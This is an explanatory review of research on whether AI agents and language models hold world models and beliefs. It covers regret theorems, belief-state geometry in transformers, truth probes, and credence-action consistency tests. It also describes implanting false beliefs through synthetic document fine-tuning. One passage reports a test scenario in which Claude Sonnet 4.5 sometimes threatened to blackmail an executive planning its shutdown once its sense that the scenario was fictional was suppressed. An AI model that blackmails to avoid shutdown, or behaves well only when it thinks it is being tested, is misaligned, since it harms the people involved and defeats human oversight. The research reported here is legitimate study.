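They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell from 0.17 for agents with little training and short goals to 0.03 for those with the most training and long goals. The procedure worked well on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. But these agents already had an explicit world model and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not whether agents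 built without one acquire one.

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem that agents able to adapt to many changes in their environment must learn what causes what. Suppose a barometer falls whenever a storm comes. An agent can pursue many goals knowing only that the two go together, but if someone tampers with the barometer, the agent needs to know that barometers don't cause storms. Adapting to new environments can therefore require more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

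### Average performance and memory

Real agents often act partly at random, do badly at some tasks and can't see everything around them. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar theorems for such agents. He assumes a limit only on their average regret, which is the share of the best possible chance of success that they lose.

He starts with a simple bet. Suppose a door will open with probability 0.8. Always betting that it will open wins 80 per cent of the time. An agent that makes the opposite bet in a fifth of cases wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, so its regret is 0.15. In general, if the event's probability differs from one half by *m*, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, then

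regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

An agent with low average regret therefore can't often make the worse bet, except when the event's probability is close to one half. Nayebi uses this to prove that if the agent sees the full state, we can still recover approximate transition probabilities from its choices.

If an agent doesn't observe the full state of its world, several hidden mechanisms may fit all its observations and actions. Nayebi therefore considers predictions about observations, such as "if I open this drawer, I will see a key". Simple bets show only whether the agent treats an event as more likely than not, because the same bet is best at 0.6 and at 0.9. To estimate the probability, we can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different chances of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. An ideal agent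 would rather bet on an event of probability 0.72 than enter any of the first seven, which gives an estimate of 0.7. This resembles measuring credence by the price an agent would pay for a ticket, but it doesn't depend on how much the agent values money, since winning the bet or a lottery leads to the same success.

Nayebi also concludes that low regret on some bets requires memory. Suppose a robot has watched someone put a key in either the left or the right drawer, and both drawers are now shut. Opening the left drawer will reveal the key with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on what the robot saw. If the robot's memory were the same in both cases, it would have to bet the same way in both. It would then win half its bets on average instead of 90 per cent, a regret of 0.44. So a robot with low regret on such bets must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

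If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories are the same except for how they are labelled. This provides some of the uniqueness that a scientific model of belief needs. But the tests determine what the agents must remember. If no test concerns the key, a robot can forget it and do just as well. Nayebi also has to exclude tests in which one answer is nearly always right, because an agent could do well on them by always giving that answer.

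### Belief states in a transformer

None of these theorems specifies what a world model looks like inside a machine. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They generated the training data, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe at each point. They used computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction. *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's modern commentary on Conant and Ashby, also draws on this theory.

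One of their examples is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and then repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the process is has a credence of 1/3 in each of the three positions. Suppose the first digit is a 1. The fixed 1 always produces this digit and the random position produces it half the time, so the observer should now think the fixed 1 twice as likely. The next digit is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If it is another 1, it must be the random one, and the observer knows that a 0 will follow.

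The three credences always add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle. The process in the main experiment has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C, and its points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next letter. When they used linear regression to map the 64 activations at its last layer to the three credences, the resulting points formed the same fractal.

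Several checks tested whether the method was flexible enough to find this pattern in anything. A map fitted on a fifth of the data still worked on the rest. Pairing the activations with the wrong credences made the pattern collapse to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

In a second process, two random digits determine the third. Observers with different beliefs about the hidden state often make the same prediction about the next digit but different predictions about later ones. The network preserved these differences in belief. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched the differences in next-digit predictions (0.31). Researchers could find the full pattern of belief states only by combining the activations from all the layers.

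A good predictor doesn't have to represent its beliefs in this way. Someone else had set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the second process perfectly without a linear map of the belief states. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether their networks used the belief states to make predictions.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the output of simple automata that respond to one another, and found a separate set of beliefs about each automaton. When they replaced the activations for one set with those from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those of an ideal observer with the substituted belief, though the substitution didn't work for every process.

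Keeping the beliefs separate also saves space. For ten independent components with three hidden states each, a joint belief state takes 59,048 numbers, while ten separate ones take 20 in total. This matters for language because a complete belief state about what produced a text would have far more dimensions than a network has activations.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from specially trained networks to six ordinary language models. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process, and repeated this for 40 processes. By the end of the prompt, linear probes could recover the ideal observer's credences with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the relevant activations with those for an unrelated belief made the model's predictions much worse, while replacing them with those for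 the appropriate belief kept the predictions about as good as before.

But a probe can also recover beliefs that the model has no reason to hold. Balcells and colleagues trained probes to recover the credences of an observer who assumes a different version of the process. These probes were more accurate than the correct credences alone would allow, so the activations contain more than one observer's beliefs. The models' own predictions were also less than ideal. For four example processes, the main model predicted about as accurately as a method that uses only the last four to eleven letters.

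Two other papers identify limits to the comparison with an ideal observer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, changes the ideal pattern of updating. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that knowing what an ideal observer would believe doesn't tell us whether a network will generalise to sequences absent from its training data.

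### From a world model to beliefs

When Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that its policy determines one. They state that they haven't shown whether the agent uses the model or what it knows. If a huge table listed the best first action for every goal in every situation, their procedure would recover an estimate of 0.65 for the door from it, even though that number isn't written anywhere in the table.

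An interpretationist may be content with this, because the agent acts as it would if it had the belief. A representationalist wants a single state that the agent uses for many purposes. We could test for such a state by changing it so that the robot treats the door as opening only 30 per cent of the time. Its choices should then change for ten-push goals, for hundred-push goals, and for the ordinary goal of getting into the next room. If we change the table's entries for ten-push goals, the other entries stay the same. The experiments on transformers come closer to this test than the theorems do, but they measured only the effect on next-token predictions.

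We also can't use the theorem to attribute false beliefs, because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment and therefore recovers the true probabilities. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same questions then reveal that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this assumes that the agent has a world model instead of proving it. In both versions we must also know the agent's goal, since a robot that was trying to lose would make the opposite choices.

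Even a state that a system uses to make predictions may not be about the outside world. As Shai and colleagues note, infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same data. Suppose a weather station records sun, cloud and rain as A, B and C, and a computer program produces letters with exactly the same statistics. A network trained on letters from either source could end up with the same activations, so we can't tell from the activations alone whether it has beliefs about the weather. That depends on what determines a state's content, and many philosophers think the system's history plays a part.

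Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The theory behind the transformer experiments supports the weaker claim that an ideal predictor must distinguish between hidden causes only if they affect the text that follows. Such a predictor could treat two illnesses as one if they always led patients to write the same things.

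The content of a text depends on its writer as well as on the world it describes. To predict what a flat-earther will write next, a language model needs accurate information about what flat-earthers believe, but it doesn't have to represent the earth as flat or as round.

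## Have beliefs been found inside language models?

Most people write true things most of the time, and false claims tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, is more likely than others to contain further falsehoods. A model could therefore predict text better if it kept track of which statements are true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe a model that internally tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag, together with other information, to determine its output. They argue that if researchers found such a tag, it would make sense to attribute beliefs to the model.

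Researchers had a practical reason to look for beliefs inside language models. Bets don't reliably reveal a model's credences, because the model never receives its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change its activations, and return it to the same starting state before each question.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with a large set of clearly true or clearly false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". They run the language model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, or stage of the computation. They usually do this at the last word, when the model has processed the whole statement. They then train a probe to predict from these activations whether the statement is true.

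The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose there were only two activations, *a* and *b*, and training gave the probe the formula

Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(2*a* − *b*)</sup>)

If "Paris is in France" produces *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, the total is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. If "Paris is in Spain" produces *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, the total is −2 and the probability is 0.12. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the probe works the same way. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a statement's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

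The researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject. Since the probe receives the activations and not the words, it can succeed only if the activations contain information that correlates with truth.

The 0.92 in this example is the probe's estimate, based on the labels that researchers gave to other statements with similar activations. It isn't the language model's credence that Paris is in France, and the model could be completely certain of this or have no belief about it at all.

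The model may also not use the information that a probe finds. A doctor can often hear from a patient's voice that she has a cold, but the patient doesn't use the sound of her voice to decide anything. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The model correctly classified only 7 of the 17 coherent ones. A probe on its activations separated coherent from incoherent statements much better, with an accuracy of 0.79 averaged over the two groups, where guessing gives 0.5. Perhaps the activations contained information about coherence that the model didn't use in its answers. Or perhaps the probe relied on some other feature of the coherent statements, all of which Lee had written as controls. To find out whether a model uses information, researchers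 have to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Accuracy, and the trouble with "not"

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees.

Accuracy means that what we read from the state should mostly be true, at least on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise the supposed beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We start by assuming she is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy.

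Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know. On these questions, truth nearly always goes together with other properties. Most true statements in the test set are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a very accurate probe may be detecting one of those properties instead of truth.

This is roughly what happened to one of the earliest truth probes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included "Penguins can fly" but nothing like "Penguins cannot fly". They report that when they repeated the experiment with negated sentences, accuracy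 on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Adding other negated sentences to the training set didn't solve the problem.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth affects the activations of several language models along two directions instead of one. The first direction shows whether the whole statement is true. The second in effect shows whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in Spain" scores positively on the first direction because it is true, and negatively on the second because "Paris is in Spain" is false.

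Suppose a true statement scores +1 on the direction for the whole statement and a false one −1, and that the corresponding scores on the other direction are +1.5 and −1.5. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" has no reason to separate the two directions, so it adds the scores together:

| Statement | Whole statement | Without "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
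| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The probe gets the first two statements right and the last two wrong. With these numbers, it would do worse than chance on negated sentences. Training on both negated and non-negated sentences lets a probe find the direction for the whole statement by itself. This fixes the failure, but it doesn't show how many other properties still coincide with truth in the researchers' data.

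### Coherence without the right answers

If a model believes that Paris is in France, it shouldn't also believe that Paris is not in France. Coherence requires that what we read from the model's state respects such logical relations. It also requires that the reading is the same for sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work for combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

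We can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but anyone with a credence of 0.7 that it is even should have a credence of 0.3 that it isn't. Collin Burns and three colleagues based a method on this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe, without any labels, to make this quantity as small as possible:

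(1 − *p*<sup>+</sup> − *p*<sup>−</sup>)² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)²

Here *p*<sup>+</sup> is the probe's output for the statement and *p*<sup>−</sup> its output for the negation. The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, but it also makes the probe useless for measuring credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is.

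Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30B, using simple factual statements and their negations, and got between 50 and 57 per cent. The worst possible score is 50 per cent, because researchers can reverse the answers of a probe that is wrong more often than right.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many properties satisfy the requirement, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. For any yes-or-no property of the original statement, such as whether it begins with a vowel, a probe could output 1 for the statement and 0 for its negation if the statement has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The outputs would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the penalty would be zero. As long as the activations contain the necessary information, the penalty doesn't favour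 a probe that detects truth over one that detects initial vowels. The same is true of the property "most Westerners believe it", which a language model is more likely to track.

### One direction or several?

Uniformity requires a single method of reading a model's state that works on every subject. If we needed one probe for beliefs about cities, another for numbers and a third for job applicants, we could read beliefs only on subjects where we already knew the answers needed to train a probe. Researchers test for uniformity by training a probe on some subjects and applying it to others.

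In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of truth. Simple statements on different subjects often shared a direction, but statements about cities and their negations had somewhat different directions, a pattern that Bürger and his colleagues later explained. Truth directions seem to be more uniform in larger models. One of the researchers said in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise* that probes carried over to new kinds of statement better in the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 than in smaller versions.

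Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model could keep track of truth in a piecemeal way that no single probe can read. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. A failed test may also be due more to our methods than to the model. For example, models might evaluate "A and B" at a later layer than "A", and a probe that took this into account could work everywhere.

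### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The remaining criterion, use, distinguishes a belief from the sound of the patient's voice. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, and shifted its activations along their direction of truth while it processed each statement. This made the model more likely to call true statements false and false statements true.

That shows that the model uses the direction to answer questions about truth. But the direction might only represent "the answer expected here is 'True'", and so affect nothing else. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. We tell a model that it is raining and ask whether it should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Then we move its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the direction affects its advice about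 what to do as well as its answers about truth.

Such tests are harder to design for beliefs than for grammar. If we change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, it should continue with "is" instead of "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help a model that aims to deceive us as well as one that aims to be honest, but the two produce quite different outputs.

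Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the activations passed between layers and on those of single attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. In large models, the probes were very sensitive to truth, and moving activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour. Training probes on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism.

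Moderate coherence is a more serious shortcoming than it sounds. If the reading changes when we rephrase a sentence, it isn't clear that the state is about the proposition, since the proposition hasn't changed. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that human beliefs aren't fully coherent either, so we shouldn't require full coherence. But they don't say how much coherence is enough, or whether strong results on the other criteria can make up for weak coherence.

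### Giving a model a false belief

Another way to study beliefs is to create one and see what it does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, took 24 false claims and tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, believe each of them. One was that cakes bake best at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They compared three methods:

- They wrote a persuasive prompt that presented the claim as fact.
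- They used an existing technique to edit the particular weights associated with the claim.
- They had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim is true, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. This is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

To see whether the models applied the claim or merely repeated it, the researchers gave them tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Prompted models and models trained on the documents usually did these tasks as if the claim were true, but models with edited weights mostly didn't.

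They then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the models trained on documents usually held on to it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a test with six claims on another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning of up to 1,200 tokens didn't consistently weaken the belief either.

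The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) used the cube when solving physics problems. But when asked to criticise a text containing the same claim, it identified the claim as false. A dispositionalist could say that this model half believes the claim, since it has only some of the tendencies of a believer.

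Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on ordinary facts and applied it to the edited models. They counted a false claim as implanted only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false. By this measure, prompting and document training both worked for most claims, again except the most blatant falsehoods.

In a harder test, they implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising implanted material. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed only the most plausible ones, namely all the invented events dated after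 the end of the model's original training data and three of the five dated shortly before.

So the activations still distinguished most of the implanted claims from facts. This needn't mean that the model disbelieved the claims. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and others that respond to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have used this difference.

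### When one belief disturbs the others

Implanting a belief can also change other beliefs unintentionally. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that mention invented companies and people. They measured whether a model took something to be real by giving it sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. In Qwen3-14B, average belief in the invented things rose from 25 to 95 per cent, as intended. But the same training also raised the model's probability that Harry Potter is real from 1 to 55 per cent. The researchers call this side effect "reality drift".

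Nutter and colleagues reduced it with a method called grafting. Researchers usually train the finished assistant on their synthetic documents. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model, the version that existed before developers turned it into an assistant. They recorded how each weight changed and added those changes to the finished assistant's weights. Grafting installed the intended beliefs just as strongly, at 98 per cent, while Harry Potter's chance of being real rose only to 25 per cent.

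Two features of Slocum and colleagues' method make reality drift a less likely explanation of the earlier results. A model that had become readier to call anything true would appear to accept an implanted claim, but their standard probe had to classify the original fact as false as well. They also began each document with a special tag, which roughly halved reality drift when Nutter and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-14B.

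The study also measured belief in two ways. Both showed that the training had blurred the difference between fact and fiction, but they gave different results for which beliefs had changed most. When Nutter and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to complete sentences, it had mainly become more likely to treat made-up things as real. When they applied a truth probe to statements that various things exist, the gap between real and made-up things shrank from 30 points to 10, mainly because the average score for real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent. The score for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. As with alcohol and mercury thermometers, we would need to know the true value to say which measure was right.

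### States that a model can put into words

A truth probe finds only the property researchers train it to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method that doesn't require choosing a property in advance. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gave them a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, and each direction makes the model more likely to output its token, immediately or later.

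The averaging matters because activations can have unusual effects in a particular context. In a question about legs, the state for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8", but over many contexts it mainly makes "spider" more likely. Only a few dozen of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The researchers call the patterns these directions form the "J-space", after the Jacobian matrix used in the calculation.

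Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model uses these states in its reasoning. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appears partway through the computation, and Claude answers "8". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". In four questions about France, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency.

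This is the kind of evidence representationalists want, because a single change altered all four answers consistently. However, the model doesn't use the J-space for everything. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Whether Claude then believed the passage was in French depends on which of these tasks we count as evidence.

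One experiment comes close to changing a belief about the model's own situation. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, and its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" while it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The natural interpretation is that the model took the scenario to be staged, and that this partly explained its good behaviour.

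However, the method lists words rather than beliefs. It detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. The word "fictional" alone doesn't identify a proposition or the model's attitude towards it. Chalmers's proposed "thought logging", a running record of a system's propositional attitudes, would have to record both. Another limitation is that Anthropic was studying its own models, though its code is public and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, written outside the company, reproduces a small example on an open model.

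### Truth, or what people say?

The main objection to truth probes is that they may track what people commonly say, what sounds plausible, or what answer the prompt calls for, rather than what the model takes to be true. These all agree on ordinary facts, so researchers can learn more from cases where they differ.

Implanted claims help separate what the model has learned from what most people say. Nearly every cookbook recommends 350 °F, but after the model is trained on the documents, the standard probe classifies 450 °F as correct, so it isn't just detecting the consensus. A critic could reply that the claim is now common in the model's training text, and that the probe detects only this. But people also get many of their beliefs from reading. We say that someone believes what she read, rather than just remembering it, if she relies on it to work out other things. The smart oven and maintenance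 budget cases test whether the model does this, which the probe can't show.

Plausibility is harder to rule out. The harder probe detected none of the invented events from after the end of the training data. But Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events for this category, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions these events hadn't happened. Llama 3.3 70B tended to favour the false versions even before any editing. In these cases, a state that tracks plausibility would look the same as a state that tracks belief. Surprising falsehoods would be a better test, and the harder probe usually detected those.

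A standard probe's output can also depend on the context. When models were prompted to make false claims, the probe classified those claims as true, although the models often dropped them when challenged. We therefore can't tell from a single reading of such a probe whether a model has a lasting belief or is going along with its instructions.

Stories provide another test, because a character's belief can differ from the facts. For example, Anna may believe a cup is blue when it is really red. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained separate probes on individual attention heads to read the true state of affairs and a character's belief. Many heads carried information about the true state. Probes for the character's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but were over 80 per cent accurate on a small group in the middle layers. *Brittle Minds, Fixable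 Activations* (2024) later studied 12 models and found that such representations are sensitive to changes in the prompt.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, went further by changing the activations. They found that the models they tested use two mechanisms to keep Anna's belief separate from reality. One works like a slot that holds a colour, and the other selects whether to answer about Anna or the world. When they moved the slot's contents from one kind of question to the other, the answer shifted 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the transferred colour. The slot apparently doesn't record whether "blue" is a fact or only Anna's belief, so a probe that reads only the slot could find the right content but attribute it to the wrong believer.

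The same problem arises when the character is the model itself. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one playing a believer. A model playing the role well would also design the oven for 450 °F and defend that temperature in a debate. The post considers using harmful claims, which a model might refuse to act out, but concludes that this isn't fully reliable either.

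Internal evidence may help show whether a model with an implanted belief is only acting. Anthropic found that when Claude plays a character other than itself, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear in its J-space at the start of each turn. Researchers could look for the same signs in a model with an implanted belief. If they found none, and the model relied on the claim in every task, an interpretationist would have no reason to say the model was acting. Others would still distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for some purpose. A lawyer, for example, may argue for months that her client is honest without believing it, and whether she lends him money would be better evidence of what she believes.

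## Do language models act on the beliefs they report?

If a lawyer vouches for her client in court but won't lend him money, we have reason to doubt that she believes what she said. We can test a language model similarly by asking it how likely something is, then giving it a decision that depends on that likelihood. The decision also depends on the model's goals, but *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) derives a test that works even if we don't know them.

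### Knowing more than one says

Suppose a model reads the records of 100 patients and reports a credence of 0.5 that each patient is ill. Fifty of them are ill, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model decides whom to treat, and it treats 40 of the ill patients and 10 of the healthy ones. If its credence really were 0.5 in every case, it would treat about as many healthy patients as ill ones. Its decisions must therefore draw on information that its reports leave out.

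To make this argument general, Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that is only roughly rational. It chooses the probability *q*<sub>*a*</sub> of each action *a* so as to maximise

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *q*<sub>*a*</sub> · EU(*a*) − *C*(*q*)

where EU(*a*) is the expected utility of the action given the agent's credence, and *C* is a penalty, for example for departing from a habitual way of choosing. The formula covers agents that sometimes pick the second-best action, as well as many other departures from strict rationality. A patient's record affects it only through the credence. Two patients with the same credence therefore have the same chance of treatment, even if one is ill and the other is healthy. In other words, once we know the agent's credence, its action tells us nothing more about the patient's true state. This is called conditional independence. If a model's reports and actions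 violate it, no choice of utilities or penalty can make those reports the credences behind the actions.

The argument assumes that utility depends on the action and whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the record. Without that assumption, we could explain the agent's choice of patients by saying that it likes treating people with those exact records. Any behaviour would then fit any credence, just as a stone's behaviour fits the belief that it must lie still.

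A model can pass this test even if its credences are inaccurate. If 50 of 100 patients were ill, and the model reported a credence of 0.9 that each patient was ill, its credence would be far too high. But if it treated 30 of the ill patients and 30 of the healthy ones, knowing which patients it treated wouldn't help predict who was ill.

A model that reported random numbers and treated patients at random would also pass, so Yamin and colleagues add a second condition. As the reported credence rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Suppose the model can diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide, and we give these options the values 1, 0 and 0.5. At a credence of 0.3, it chooses them 10, 50 and 40 per cent of the time, so the average value is 0.3. At a credence of 0.6, it chooses them 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the time,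 and the average rises to 0.6, as the condition requires. The values can be any numbers that aren't all equal, but the same set must work at every level of credence.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all we can test from outside without further assumptions about the model's utilities. If both hold, some roughly rational agent with the reported credences would produce exactly the same data, but this doesn't prove that the model holds those credences. For example, a model might always report the square of its credence, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.8 becomes 0.64. We could still work out its credence from its report, and a higher report would still mean a higher credence, so the model would pass both tests while understating its credence whenever it was unsure. The tests also can't rule out a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

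### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to diagnosing heart disease and diabetes, using real patient data, and to identifying the causes of fever and crying in children, using statistical models built by a paediatrician. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and task violated conditional independence. To measure the size of the violations, the researchers compared predictions of who was ill based on the reported credence alone with predictions based on both the credence and the action. In the invented example, adding the action would reduce the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, a 36 per cent reduction. The average reduction was about 5 per cent for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning,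 and 15 per cent for Llama. The reports from DeepSeek and GPT-5 therefore contained most of the information behind their decisions. The second condition clearly held in nine of the 16 combinations, clearly failed in one (Llama on fever), and was borderline in the other six.

A model can produce a violation even if it is sincere throughout. If its credence varies a little from one conversation to the next, its report and its decision reflect different noisy judgements of the record, and together they predict illness better than either does alone. Rounding has a similar effect. A model that reports credences of 0.46 and 0.54 both as 0.5 can still make decisions that depend on which it holds.

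Sincerely reported beliefs can still be incoherent. For example, a model's credence that a patient is ill should equal the average of the credences it would have if it learned that she had a further symptom and if it learned that she didn't, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The models usually violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical method did. A model that did well on tests comparing its reports with its decisions didn't necessarily do well on this test.

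### Inferring a belief from many answers

If a single report is a noisy measurement, we can take more than one. Smolin and Wilder, as we saw, inferred one number per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. Besides kidney disease, they tested nine models on spotting the hidden enemy in transcripts of the bluffing game Werewolf and on predicting the results of social science experiments. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

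Asking for a probability was a good way to measure the inferred belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive success that all the other answers gave together. Smolin and Wilder also applied the conditional independence test to the inferred beliefs, and for capable models the actions usually added little. This fits the suggestion that noise caused some of the earlier violations, though the models and tasks were different.

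They then checked whether models would act on a belief consistently when the same decision was worded differently. For example, we can tell a model that an action is worth taking only if its credence is above one third, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. A rational agent that cares only about the average result should use a threshold of one third each time. The strongest models came close to this. Weaker models used different thresholds for different wordings, and often needed to be more confident before they would bet.

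People who dislike risk also hesitate to bet, so this difference isn't necessarily irrational. It also doesn't show that the weaker models lacked beliefs, because their decisions in all three versions tracked the same inferred number, although it had to be higher in some versions than in others before they acted. For the strongest models, formulas fitted to two versions of the decision in two subjects also predicted decisions in the third version and the third subject, which a mere summary of past answers would be unlikely to do.

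### Does a model know why it chose?

A model might report its credence correctly and still be wrong about what led to its decision. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) asked four small models, each with and without extra reasoning, to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients would keep to the treatment. The model had to choose the option that would lead to the better outcome over five years and name the attribute that mattered most.

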